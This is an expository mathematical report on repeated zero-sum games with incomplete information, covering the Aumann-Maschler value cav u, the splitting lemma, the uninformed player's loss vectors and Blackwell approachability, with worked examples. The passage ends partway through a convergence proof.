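# Approachability and the uninformed player in long games of incomplete information

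## The repeated game and its long-run value

In a repeated game with incomplete information, players meet in the same situation many times, and at least one of them does not know exactly what that situation is. In the simplest version, two players with opposed interests play the same table of payoffs repeatedly. The informed player knows which of several possible tables is in force, while the uninformed player can learn about it only by watching what the informed player does. The main questions are how much this knowledge is worth over a long run of play and how the uninformed player can limit the disadvantage of lacking it. Renault's survey, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, mentions firms that do not know their competitors' production costs, traders who bargain over an asset of uncertain final value, and a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's internal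 communications.

The model grew out of arms control. In 1964 Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm that Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn had founded in the early 1960s, began to work for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the disarmament negotiations in Geneva. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler were both on the project. Aumann told Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that they noticed these negotiations took place again and again. This suggested a repeated game, but one in which neither the Americans nor the Soviets knew how many weapons the other side held, so a proposal in one round might change what the other side believed in the next. Richard Stearns joined the research, which the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on Aumann's work places between 1965 and 1968.

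The reports stayed unpublished for almost thirty years. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls discovering them in 1978 as three codes (ACDA ST/80, ST/116 and ST/143) in another paper's references, and getting hold of them only because a colleague had copies. MIT Press published them as Aumann and Maschler (1995), *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In the disarmament problem behind the work, neither side could be sure even of its own payoff from a given agreement, because that depended on the other side's arsenal and weapons technology. The basic model simplifies this by making only one player ignorant, and only of which payoff table is in force.

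### The rules of play

Let K be a finite set of states. Each state k has a matrix G^k, and all the matrices have the same rows and columns. The entry G^k(i, j) is the amount player 2 pays player 1 when the state is k, player 1 picks row i and player 2 picks column j. Player 1 wants to maximize this payment and player 2 wants to minimize it.

Before play begins, chance selects one state according to the prior p, a probability vector in which p_k is the probability of state k. Both players know the prior and all the tables, but only player 1 learns which state was selected. The state stays the same throughout the game. At each stage t = 1, 2, 3, ..., the players simultaneously choose a row and a column, and then both see the chosen pair.

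Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, states some conditions that are easy to overlook. The players receive their payoffs but do not observe them, they remember everything they have seen, and the rules are common knowledge. Player 1 can still work out the payoff from the row, the column and the state, but Player 2 cannot, having seen only the row and the column.

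Even a single table calls for randomisation. A mixed action is a probability distribution over the rows, for player 1, or over the columns, for player 2. Write G(x, y) for the expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed row x and player 2 the mixed column y. A player 1 who had to commit to x first, and then face the most damaging reply, could secure

max over x of min over y of G(x, y).

A player 2 who had to commit first could hold the payment down to

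min over y of max over x of G(x, y).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal for every finite table, a result called the minimax theorem. The common number is the value of the table, and a mixed action that secures it is optimal. Repetition matters in the repeated game only because the players have different information. If both knew the state, they would be repeating a fixed zero-sum table, and Laraki and Sorin point out in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that such a table has the same value and the same optimal play however often the players repeat it.

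In the repeated game a strategy is a complete plan. For player 1 it specifies a mixed row for every state and every possible history of past rows and columns. For player 2 it specifies a mixed column for every history, and the state cannot enter. Given the prior p, a strategy σ of player 1 and a strategy τ of player 2, the average payoff over T stages is

γ_T(p, σ, τ) = E[ (G^k(i_1, j_1) + … + G^k(i_T, j_T)) / T ],

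where the expectation covers the draw of the state as well as the players' own randomisation. Seen from player 2's side, the same number is the average cost.

### Two games, and what happens when player 1 talks too much

Two examples from Renault's survey show how the effect of information can differ between games. Each has two states, a and b, and in all two-state examples p denotes the probability of state a. In the first, the diagonal game, player 1's payoff is positive in one cell of each state's matrix and zero in the others.

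| Diagonal game | Left, state a | Right, state a | Left, state b | Right, state b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely. In a single stage, player 1 does best by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Whichever column player 2 picks, player 1 gets 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1/2. But the row reveals the state. After seeing Top, player 2 knows that the state is a and plays Right from then on. After seeing Bottom, player 2 plays Left. Player 1 gets 0 in every stage after the first, so the expected average payoff over T stages is only 1/(2T).

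Player 1 could instead ignore the state and toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom at every stage. Player 2 then learns nothing, and Player 1's expected payoff is 1/4 at every stage, whichever column Player 2 chooses. The two plans tie in a two-stage game, but concealing the state is better in any longer game. As the number of stages grows, concealment still averages 1/4 per stage, while the average from the other plan tends to zero.

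The second example, the three-column game, is less obliging.

| Three-column game | Left, a | Middle, a | Right, a | Left, b | Middle, b | Right, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose again that the states are equally likely. Player 1's two pure policies, revealing the state and revealing nothing, are then both worth zero. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and the payoff is zero. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 plays Right, where the payoffs of +2 and −2 average to zero.

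Player 1 can also reveal the state partially. Suppose player 1 picks one row at the outset and plays it forever, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. If player 2 sees Top at the first stage, Bayes' rule raises the probability of state a from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief, player 1's expected payoff per stage is 4 · 3/4 = 3 against Left, 4 · 1/4 = 1 against Middle, and 2 · 3/4 − 2 · 1/4 = 1 against Right, so player 2 cannot hold it below 1. The calculation after Bottom is symmetric. This partial disclosure therefore secures player 1 an average of 1 per stage, whereas revealing nothing or revealing the state fully secures 0.

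The three-column game also shows how much it matters that player 2 does not see the payoffs. The entry in every cell differs between the two states, so a single observed payment would identify the state, and player 2 could pay zero from the second stage on. In the diagonal game, only two of the four cells would reveal the state.

There are also games in which player 1 loses nothing by revealing the state. In an example from Renault's survey, G^a is zero except for a −1 at (Bottom, Right), and G^b is zero except for a −1 at (Top, Left). Player 1 plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b and gets 0 at every stage, which is the most possible because no entry is positive. Aumann and Maschler's first report, written in 1966 and reprinted in Aumann (2025), *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, divides the cases in the same way, with successive headings on a player who cannot benefit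 in the long run from the information, one who should disclose it, and one who should disclose part of it.

Hart's 1982 paper describes the same dilemma on a stock exchange. Someone with inside news of a small company's success wants to buy its shares, but a large order will alert everyone else and drive up the price. The order has to be small enough to go unnoticed but large enough to be worth the trouble. In the interview with Hart, Aumann summed up the theory's main insight as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it."

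### The non-revealing value and the curve above it

All of these cases fit into a single picture. Suppose first that player 1 makes no use of the state. Since only expected payoffs matter, the players might as well be playing the average game

G(q) = Σ_k q_k G^k,

the single table in which each entry is the average of the entries in the state tables, with weights q. Here q is player 2's current belief about the state, which at the start is the prior. The non-revealing value u(q) is the value of this average table. By playing an optimal mixed row of G(p) afresh at every stage, player 1 can secure u(p) per stage however long the game lasts.

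In the diagonal game the average table has p at Top and Left, 1 − p at Bottom and Right, and zeros elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, Left yields px and Right yields (1 − p)(1 − x). These are equal at x = 1 − p, and the common amount is

u(p) = p(1 − p).

The curve is a single hump, zero at both ends and 1/4 in the middle.

In the three-column game the average table has 4p in both cells of the Left column and 4(1 − p) in both cells of the Middle column. Player 1's choice of row makes no difference there. In the Right column, Top yields 4p − 2 and Bottom yields 2 − 4p, so player 1 should pick whichever is positive. Player 2 then chooses the cheapest column:

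u(p) = min( 4p, 4(1 − p), |4p − 2| ).

This graph is shaped like the letter M. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, drops to 0 at p = 1/2, climbs back to 1 at p = 3/4 and falls to 0 at p = 1. If player 1 reveals nothing, p = 1/2 is worse for player 1 than any other prior except p = 0 and p = 1, where the value is also 0 and player 1 has no private information.

The concavification of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two states one can picture a string pulled tight over the graph from above. It touches the graph where u already bulges upward, and it runs straight across the dips. The diagonal game's u is concave already, so cav u(p) = p(1 − p). Over the M the string runs level from one peak to the other, which gives

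cav u(p) = min( 4p, 1, 4(1 − p) ).

At p = 1/2 this is 1, the amount the informed player guaranteed with the partial leak. In the harmless game, where the informed player loses nothing by revealing the state, u(p) = −p(1 − p). This function is convex and equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so cav u is 0 everywhere.

The policies can now be read off the graph. Silence earns the height of u at the prior. Full disclosure earns the average of the values of the separate state tables, weighted by the prior, which with two states is the height of the chord joining the two ends of the graph. A partial leak earns the height of some other chord over the prior, and cav u(p) is the height of the best chord available. For more than two states the same idea holds in more dimensions:

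cav u(p) = max Σ_s λ_s u(q^s),

where the maximum runs over all ways of writing p as a finite average Σ_s λ_s q^s of beliefs q^s, with positive weights λ_s that add up to 1.

### Splitting the prior

We still need to show that player 1 can produce the beliefs at the ends of the best chord. Whatever signals player 1 sends, Bayes' rule requires player 2's later beliefs to average out to the prior. Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma is the converse, that player 1 can produce any collection of beliefs that averages out to the prior.

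Take beliefs q^s and positive weights λ_s with p = Σ_s λ_s q^s. Let player 1 draw a signal s at random, with a probability that depends on the state:

x_k(s) = λ_s · q^s_k / p_k, for every state k with p_k > 0.

For each k these probabilities sum to 1 over the signals, because Σ_s λ_s q^s_k = p_k. The overall probability of signal s is Σ_k p_k x_k(s) = λ_s Σ_k q^s_k = λ_s. And after signal s the probability of state k is p_k x_k(s)/λ_s = q^s_k, as required. (States of prior probability zero never occur, so their signals do not matter.)

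The formula gives the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 used earlier when applied to the three-column game with an even prior, weights of 1/2 and target beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4. If state a instead has probability 2/5, player 1 reaches the same two peaks by playing Top forever with probability 9/16 in state a and 1/8 in state b, and Bottom forever otherwise. Player 2 then sees Top with probability 3/10 and Bottom with probability 7/10, and the average cost is again at least 1. When p is below 1/4 or above 3/4, u and cav u coincide, and player 1 gains nothing by revealing information about the state.

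Player 1's half of the main theorem now follows. Choose a split of the prior that attains cav u(p). Draw s once, before the first stage, by the rule above. Then, at every stage, play an optimal mixed row of the average game G(q^s), independently of the past and without looking at the state again. Once s is given, the rows carry no further information about the state. Player 2's columns depend only on past rows and columns, so they carry none either. Given s, then, the state still has distribution q^s at every later stage, and the expected payoff of that stage is at least u(q^s), whatever player 2 does. Averaging over the signals gives

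γ_T(p, σ, τ) ≥ Σ_s λ_s u(q^s) = cav u(p)

for every strategy τ of player 2 and every length T. The bound would hold even if player 1 announced s aloud.

Player 1 thus needs to release information only once, at the beginning. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, show that this is true not only for long-run averages but for any payoff that does not depend on what happens in any finite number of stages. In each such game, the most that player 1 can secure is the concavification of the corresponding non-revealing value. They argue that player 1 gains nothing by delaying, because player 2 could wait until player 1 had finished releasing information and play well from then on, and the stages lost in the meantime would not affect the payoff.

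### Values that do not depend on the length of the game

For each fixed T the game is finite, so the minimax theorem gives it a value v_T(p). One could define the long-run value as the limit of these values as T grows, but Laraki and Sorin object that good play might then depend heavily on the exact number of stages, which the players may not know. The diagonal game with an even prior shows this on a small scale. Player 1 can toss the coin for T − 1 stages and then, in the last stage, when revealing the state can do no more harm, play the row that fits it. This raises the average payoff from 1/4 to 1/4 + 1/(4T), but only if player 1 knows which stage is the last.

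The uniform value is the stricter notion because each player must first choose a strategy, which must then do well against every strategy of the opponent and in every game that is long enough. Player 1 can guarantee v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy σ and a length T_0 such that γ_T(p, σ, τ) ≥ v − ε for every T ≥ T_0 and every strategy τ of player 2. Player 2 can guarantee v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy τ and a length T_0 such that γ_T(p, σ, τ) ≤ v + ε for every T ≥ T_0 and every σ. If both can guarantee the same v, it is the uniform value of the game. As Renault notes, a uniform value is unique if it exists. The values of the T-stage games converge to it, and so do the values of discounted games, in which later payoffs count for less, as the players become more patient.

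Castellon Koltun and colleagues recount Aumann and Maschler's practical reasons for caring about such strategies. The players of a finite game may not know its length, or may find it too cumbersome to take into account, so they need a rule of thumb that is nearly right for every long horizon. More recently, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) extends the idea to general weightings of the stages and states, without proof, that every zero-sum repeated game with incomplete information on one side has robust optimal strategies.

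Aumann and Maschler proved that, for every prior p, the repeated game has a uniform value equal to cav u(p). With an even prior, this value is 1/4 in the diagonal game and 1 in the three-column game. The splitting argument proves the part about player 1 without needing ε or T_0, since the bound holds from the first stage.

The other half of the theorem is that player 2 can also guarantee cav u(p), and nothing so far explains how. Player 2 has no private information to reveal or conceal, and does not know player 1's rule for choosing rows. Sorin writes in his review that this side of the analysis "requires new tools", which Aumann and Maschler found in David Blackwell's 1956 work on games with vector payoffs. The rest of this report examines what player 2 can do and how much player 2 loses in each state.

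## Why the uninformed player must do well in every state at once

Player 2 has one plan for all the states, while player 1 has a separate plan for each. For the T-stage game, Renault gives a short calculation that uses this difference to describe player 2's whole problem.

### One plan against many

Write γ_T^k(σ^k, τ) for the expected average cost over T stages when the state is k, player 1 follows σ^k, the part of the strategy σ meant for that state, and player 2 follows τ. Before the draw, the expected cost is

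γ_T(p, σ, τ) = Σ_k p_k γ_T^k(σ^k, τ).

Now fix τ and let player 1 do as much damage as possible. The plan for state a affects only the term for state a, the plan for state b affects only the term for state b, and nothing ties the plans together. Player 1 therefore maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. Let

C_k(τ) = max over σ^k of γ_T^k(σ^k, τ)

be the worst cost that τ allows in state k. The most that player 1 can extract from τ is Σ_k p_k C_k(τ), and player 2 wants to make this as small as possible, so

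v_T(p) = min over τ of Σ_k p_k C_k(τ).

The minimum cannot move inside the sum as the maximum did, because the same τ appears in every term. If player 2 could choose a separate τ for each state, the result would be the prior-weighted average of the values of the state tables, which is the game's expected value when both players know the state. In the diagonal game that average is 0, but the true value with an even prior never falls below 1/4.

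A strategy's guarantees for player 2 can be summarized as a vector of worst-case average losses, one for each state. Suppose that in the diagonal game player 2 plays Left with probability y at every stage, regardless of history. In state a, player 1 does best by always playing Top, and player 2 loses y per stage on average. In state b, player 1 does best by always playing Bottom, and player 2 loses 1 − y. The vector is therefore (y, 1 − y). If the two states are equally likely, the expected loss is 1/2 for every y, which is twice the long-run value. To guarantee the long-run value, player 2 must react to the rows player 1 chooses.

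The identity also has a geometric interpretation. For a fixed τ, the sum Σ_k p_k C_k(τ) is linear in p, so with two states each strategy τ gives a straight line over the range of priors. The value v_T is the lower envelope of these lines. Renault uses this to show that v_T is concave in p.

### The trouble with beliefs

To learn from player 1's moves by Bayes' rule, player 2 has to assume a strategy for player 1, who is free to play another. The natural method is to start from the prior, revise it after every row, and play well against the current belief. As in the splitting calculation, each revision requires the probability with which player 1 plays the observed row in each state. Those probabilities are part of player 1's strategy, which player 2 does not know.

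Suppose that in the diagonal game player 2 expects player 1 to reveal the state at the first stage by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. After seeing Top, player 2 concludes that the state is a and plays Right forever, which holds player 1's payoff to 0 in state a. In state b, however, player 1 can play Top once and Bottom from then on. Player 1's payoff is then 0 at the first stage and 1 at each later stage, so the average over T stages is (T − 1)/T, which approaches 1 instead of 1/4. If player 2 thinks that the rows after the first carry no information, the repeated Bottoms don't change player 2's belief, because it already gives state b probability zero and Bayes' rule cannot make that probability positive. Player 1 can use the same trick in state a by playing Bottom once and Top from then on. In the long run, player 1's highest average payoffs in the two states are therefore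 (1, 1), the worst possible result for player 2 in this game. Player 2 would do better to ignore player 1's moves and toss a fair coin at every stage, which gives (1/2, 1/2).

Player 2 can still be exploited after assuming that player 1 plays an optimal strategy, rather than the poor strategy of full revelation. With an even prior in the diagonal game, an optimal strategy for player 1 is to ignore the state and toss a fair coin between the rows. Every sequence of rows is then equally likely in both states, so player 2's belief stays at 1/2 and the optimal reply is a fair coin between the columns. Player 1 can exploit this by playing Top forever in state a and Bottom forever in state b. This fully reveals the state, but player 2 attributes the long run of identical rows to luck and loses 1/2 per stage.

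A wrong assumption about player 1's strategy can hurt player 2 more in the three-column game. Suppose player 2 assumes that player 1 uses the optimal partial leak described earlier, under which Top raises the belief in state a to 3/4. Middle is an optimal column at that belief, but a player 1 who always starts with Top in state b then collects 4 at every later stage. After Bottom, player 2 may play Left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 in state a. The value at this prior is 1, and 4 is the largest entry in either table.

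Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2018), in *Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, point out that in discounted games, even if player 1 has only one optimal strategy, a player 2 who computes posteriors from it and replies optimally is "vulnerable to bluffing". An optimal reply to an optimal strategy need not itself be optimal, because it is chosen to do well against only that strategy. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) concludes that player 2, who cannot compute the next belief, should use the worst case instead.

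### What posteriors can still prove

Beliefs are still useful in proofs, where one can fix player 1's strategy and work out how well player 2 could do knowing it. Renault's survey bounds player 2's loss this way.

Suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy σ. At each stage, player 2 computes the correct belief p_t about the state and plays an optimal mixed column of the average game G(p_t). If player 1's next row does not depend on the state, player 2's expected loss at that stage is at most u(p_t). If it does, the loss can be higher, but seeing the row also changes player 2's belief. The extra loss is at most M times the expected movement of the belief, where M is the largest absolute entry in the tables and the movement is the sum of the absolute changes in the states' probabilities.

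Beliefs cannot keep moving by much. On average, tomorrow's belief equals today's, and it follows that the expected squares of all the changes in the probability of state k add up to at most p_k(1 − p_k), however long the game. Spread over T stages, the average movement is then at most of order 1/√T. Since u lies below its concavification, and the beliefs average out to the prior, the terms u(p_t) contribute at most cav u(p) on average. Altogether player 2 pays at most

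cav u(p) + (M/√T) · Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)).

For the diagonal game with an even prior this is 1/4 + 1/√T.

So far player 2 has a different reply to each σ. The T-stage game is finite, so the minimax theorem applies. If player 2 can hold player 1 down to this bound when σ is known to player 2, then some single strategy τ does so against every σ. The theorem guarantees that τ exists but does not specify its form.

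That exchange is a substantive step, and Castellon Koltun and colleagues cannot make it for their wider class of payoffs. Their player 2 also replies to a known strategy, following one plan until the belief has moved appreciably and then switching to another. They call this reply information-based, in contrast to Aumann and Maschler's payoff-based strategy, which responds to what player 2 would have lost at the last stage in each state. An information-based reply shows only that player 1 cannot secure more than cav u(p). Player 2 may have no single strategy that is good against every σ, and Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in this class that has no value.

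### Forgetting on purpose

For long-run averages, Player 2 can extend an optimal strategy of the T-stage game to the infinite game by repeating it in blocks of T stages. At the start of each block, Player 2 forgets everything that happened before and plays the strategy from the beginning.

Player 2 can safely start each block as though the prior still applied, even if player 1 has already revealed the state, because the vector of worst costs bounds the cost in every state. In state k, player 2's expected average cost in any one block is at most C_k(τ), whatever happened in earlier blocks, since player 2's behaviour in the new block does not depend on them. The same bound therefore holds for the average over any number of complete blocks, and an unfinished last block matters less as the game gets longer. The bounds, weighted by the prior, add up to v_T(p), so player 2 can guarantee v_T(p)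 in the long game for any chosen T.

Two-stage blocks of the diagonal game are enough to illustrate this. At the first stage of each block, player 2 plays Left or Right with equal probability. At the second, player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4 after seeing Top and 3/4 after seeing Bottom. In state b, an honest player 1 who plays Bottom twice expects 1/2 + 1/4, and one who bluffs with Top and then plays Bottom expects 0 + 3/4. Both plans yield 3/4 over the block, and the calculation for state a is the same with the rows exchanged. Player 1's highest expected payoff per stage is therefore 3/8 in each state, which gives the vector (3/8, 3/8). After seeing Top, player 2 favours Right just enough to make player 1 indifferent between honesty and bluffing.

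This is better than the 1/2 from the coin, and 3/8 is the value of the two-stage game at this prior. Longer blocks lower player 2's loss further, and v_T(p) tends to cav u(p) by the bound above. Together with player 1's splitting strategy, this completes the proof that the repeated game has the value cav u(p).

Playing in blocks is impractical for player 2. In the diagonal game, any fixed block length T leaves player 2 exposed to the last-stage gain of 1/(4T) in every block. To remove this excess, player 2 needs longer and longer blocks, each with its own optimal strategy. Kamble and colleagues note that player 2 can ignore its own past columns. Even so, with two rows, a T-stage strategy may need a separate mixed column after each of 2^T − 1 sequences of rows. For T = 100, that is more than 10^30 mixed columns, and the general bound still permits an excess of 1/10.

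### States as criteria

The vectors of worst costs make player 2's problem one of multi-criteria optimisation, where each choice has several scores and improving one often makes another worse. Kamble and colleagues give the example of defending two targets, where the resources that protect one leave the other exposed. In player 2's problem, the criteria are the states, and the score on each criterion is the worst cost in that state.

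One vector dominates another if it is no higher in any state and strictly lower in at least one. A vector is efficient if no other available vector dominates it. Weighting the cost in each state k by its prior probability p_k and summing reduces a vector to a single number, the expected cost Σ_k p_k C_k(τ).

If every state has positive prior probability, an optimal strategy must be efficient. Suppose τ is optimal but some τ′ dominates it, with a strictly lower cost in state m. Then

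Σ_k p_k C_k(τ) − Σ_k p_k C_k(τ′) ≥ p_m (C_m(τ) − C_m(τ′)) > 0,

because no other term in the difference is negative. The expected cost of τ′ is lower, so τ was not optimal after all. The argument carries over to long-run guarantee vectors. If l has expected cost cav u(p) and player 2 could also guarantee a vector that dominates l, the expected cost would fall below cav u(p), which player 1 can secure at every length of game.

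The proof needs p_m to be positive, as a game with two states and a single row shows. Player 2 loses 1 by playing Left in state b and nothing otherwise. If the prior gives state a probability 1, playing Left forever is optimal, since the expected loss is 0. But its loss vector is (0, 1), which is worse than the (0, 0) from playing Right forever. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, observes that one can delete states of probability zero from such a game, and the proof then works as before for the remaining states. A player 2 who distrusts the prior may prefer to keep those states and choose, among the strategies that are optimal under the prior, one that does well in them.

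The converse fails. An efficient vector can be the wrong one for the prior at hand. Pahl uses the vector (16/25, 1/25) in the diagonal game when state a has probability 1/5. Its expected cost there is

(1/5)(16/25) + (4/5)(1/25) = 4/25,

exactly the value p(1 − p), so it is optimal at that prior and therefore efficient. It accepts a high cost in the unlikely state in return for a very low one in the likely state. With an even prior the same vector costs 17/50, or 0.34, against a value of 0.25. Nothing dominates it, but player 2 is now insuring too heavily against state b.

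The table compares the long-run worst costs of several ways to play the diagonal game.

| What player 2 does | State a | State b | Expected cost at p = 1/2 | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the first row | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Tosses a fair coin at every stage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Plays Right forever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Repeats the two-stage block | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | No |
| Holds the guarantee suited to p = 1/5 | 16/25 | 1/25 | 17/50 | Yes |
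| Holds the guarantee suited to p = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |

Playing Right forever, which guarantees the vector (0, 1), is an extreme case. Player 1 can secure q(1 − q) at any prior q, so a guarantee of 0 in state a and l_b in state b must satisfy (1 − q) l_b ≥ q(1 − q), that is, l_b ≥ q, for every q below 1. Hence l_b must be at least 1. The vector (0, 1) is therefore efficient, but it is optimal only when state a is certain.

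Every efficient vector of losses minimizes a weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights, some of which may be zero. This is because player 2 can toss a coin before play to choose between two strategies, and in each state the worst loss from the mixture is at most the average of the two worst losses. The set of vectors that player 2 can guarantee is therefore convex, and every efficient point of a convex set minimizes some such sum. Kamble and colleagues accordingly look for all the efficient vectors first, then choose the one with the smallest prior-weighted sum. They acknowledge that this is harder than finding the value at a single prior.

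### Efficient compared with what?

Efficiency compares player 2's strategy only with others available to a player who does not know the state, so player 2 can play efficiently and still do worse than someone who knows it. In the diagonal game, a player 2 who knew the state would pay (0, 0), and no strategy available without that knowledge comes close to this in both states. In the three-column game with an even prior, player 2's expected payment is 0 with knowledge of the state and 1 without it. The harmless game of the previous section has no such gap, because player 2 pays at most 0 in each state whether or not player 2 knows the state.

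*High Probability Guarantees in Repeated Games* (2015) calls the uninformed player's optimal strategy "universal" because it performs as if the opponent's strategy were known. This is true of the guarantee, since knowing an optimal player 1's strategy in advance would not bring player 2's loss below cav u(p). But the knowledge can help a great deal if player 1 is careless. In the diagonal game, a player 2 who knew for certain that the first row played would reveal the state could avoid any loss afterwards, while the guarantee only limits the average loss to at most 1/4.

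To hold a guarantee in every state, player 2 can rely on the payoff tables instead of a belief. Player 2 sees each row and column played and knows the loss that pair would bring in each state, so player 2 can keep a running tally of losses for every state, although only one of them records actual losses. These tallies do not depend on any guess about player 1's strategy. Player 2 must then keep all of them within their limits at once, which is the problem that Blackwell's theorem on vector payoffs addresses.

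## Blackwell's theorem on steering an average vector

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied a repeated game in which each stage produces a vector, a list of d numbers, instead of a single payment. The model has no prior and no hidden state. As before, the players pick a row i and a column j at each stage and then see both choices. The pair yields a vector g(i, j), and both players know the whole table of vectors. One player wants the average vector to converge to a given target set, and the other wants to keep it away from that set.

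Either player may do the steering. Here it is player 2, who picks columns, because the uninformed player will use the theorem with one coordinate for each state. Write g_t for the vector at stage t, and

ḡ_t = (g_1 + … + g_t) / t

for the average after t stages.

With a single coordinate, player 2 can hold the expected payment to at most c in one stage exactly when c is at least the value of the table. With two or more coordinates, a player generally cannot force the vector into a target set in one stage. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives this as the reason for aiming at the long-run average instead. The copying game illustrates the difference.

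| Copying game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bottom | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The first coordinate of the average is the share of stages in which player 1 played Bottom, and the second is the share in which player 2 played Right. Let the target be the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. Player 2 then wants to play Right as often as player 1 plays Bottom.

Player 2 cannot guarantee this in a single stage. If player 2 plays Right with probability y, player 1 can make the expected vector (0, y) or (1, y), and in one of these the coordinates differ by at least 1/2. Over many stages, player 2 can do it by counting the Bottoms and Rights played so far. Player 2 plays Right when there have been more Bottoms, Left when there have been more Rights, and either when the counts are equal. The counts never differ by more than one, so after t stages the two shares differ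 by at most 1/t.

### Approachable and excludable sets

Let C be a closed target set, and let d_t be the distance from ḡ_t to the nearest point of C, measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. Player 2 can approach C if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy τ and a stage T such that

E[d_t] ≤ ε for every t ≥ T and every strategy σ of player 1.

As with the uniform value, a single τ has to work at every late stage. T is fixed before σ, so player 1 cannot delay convergence indefinitely. Player 1 can, however, choose σ knowing τ. Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, concludes that player 2 should plan each stage as though player 1 will see the mixed column before replying.

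Player 1 can exclude C if, for some δ > 0, player 1 can approach the set of points at distance δ or more from C. This is a much stronger condition than stopping player 2 from approaching C, because the average has to stay away from C at every late stage. If player 1 can exclude C, player 2 cannot approach it, but it is not obvious that one of them must succeed.

In one dimension, the minimax theorem determines which half-lines player 2 can approach. Player 2 can approach the set of numbers up to c if c is at least the value of the table, and otherwise player 1 can exclude it. Blackwell's title refers to extending this result to vectors.

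### The nearest-point condition

Let g(x, y) be the expected vector when player 1 uses the mixed row x and player 2 uses the mixed column y. Let R(y) be the set of vectors g(x, y) that player 1 can produce against a given y. Let ⟨v, w⟩ be the inner product of the vectors v and w, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is positive when the angle between v and w is acute, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle is obtuse.

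A closed set C is a B-set for player 2 if, for every point z outside C, there are a nearest point π of C and a mixed column y such that

⟨g(x, y) − π, z − π⟩ ≤ 0 for every mixed row x.

Geometrically, the condition concerns the hyperplane through π perpendicular to the segment from z to π (a line in two dimensions). The point z lies on one side of this hyperplane, and all of R(y) must lie on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. R(y) need not touch C, and player 1 may be able to send the expected vector far past C or off to one side of it.

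In Blackwell's strategy, player 2 computes the average ḡ_t after each stage. If ḡ_t lies in C, player 2 can play any column. Otherwise, player 2 plays the mixed column y that the condition gives for z = ḡ_t.

In the copying game, suppose player 1 has played Bottom more often than player 2 has played Right, so the average (r, s) has r > s. The nearest point on the diagonal is ((r + s)/2, (r + s)/2), and the direction from there to the average is (1, −1). If player 1 plays Bottom with probability x and player 2 plays Right with probability y, the condition becomes x − y ≤ 0. It must hold for every x up to 1, so y = 1 and player 2 plays Right. The counting rule is therefore Blackwell's strategy for this target.

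Any set R(y) is a B-set, since player 2 can play y at every stage. A player who reacts to the opponent can approach many more sets. Katz proved in *Infinitely Repeatable Games* (from a 1959 doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised) that a player who learns nothing about the opponent's choices can approach a closed set only if it contains some R(y). In the copying game, R(y) is the horizontal segment from (0, y) to (1, y), and the diagonal does not contain this segment for any y.

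### Why the average converges

Let M be a bound on the length of every vector in the table. Suppose C is a B-set and the average ḡ_t lies outside it, and let π and y be the nearest point and the mixed column that Blackwell's strategy uses at stage t + 1. The new average is a weighted mean of the old one and the new vector, so

ḡ_{t+1} − π = (t/(t+1)) (ḡ_t − π) + (1/(t+1)) (g_{t+1} − π).

The point π may no longer be the nearest point of C to the new average, but it still belongs to C, so d_{t+1} is at most the length of this vector. Squaring gives

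d_{t+1}² ≤ (t/(t+1))² d_t² + (1/(t+1))² ‖g_{t+1} − π‖² + (2t/(t+1)²) ⟨g_{t+1} − π, ḡ_t − π⟩.

The strategy is designed to control the last term, the cross term. Given the past, player 1 uses some mixed row x at this stage. The two players randomise independently, so the expected value of g_{t+1} is g(x, y), and the nearest-point condition makes the expected cross term at most zero. Player 2 does not need to know x, because y satisfies the condition for every x.

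The middle term needs a little care, since π could lie far from all the vectors in the table. Expanding around π gives

‖g_{t+1} − ḡ_t‖² = ‖g_{t+1} − π‖² + d_t² − 2⟨g_{t+1} − π, ḡ_t − π⟩.

In expectation the last two terms together are at least zero, so the expected value of ‖g_{t+1} − π‖² is at most that of ‖g_{t+1} − ḡ_t‖². Both g_{t+1} and ḡ_t have length at most M, which bounds the latter by (2M)² = 4M². Putting the pieces together,

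E[d_{t+1}² | past] ≤ (t/(t+1))² d_t² + 4M²/(t+1)².

If ḡ_t lies in C, then d_t = 0 and one more stage moves the average by at most 2M/(t+1), so the inequality still holds.

Now take expectations and multiply through by (t+1)²:

(t+1)² E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ t² E[d_t²] + 4M².

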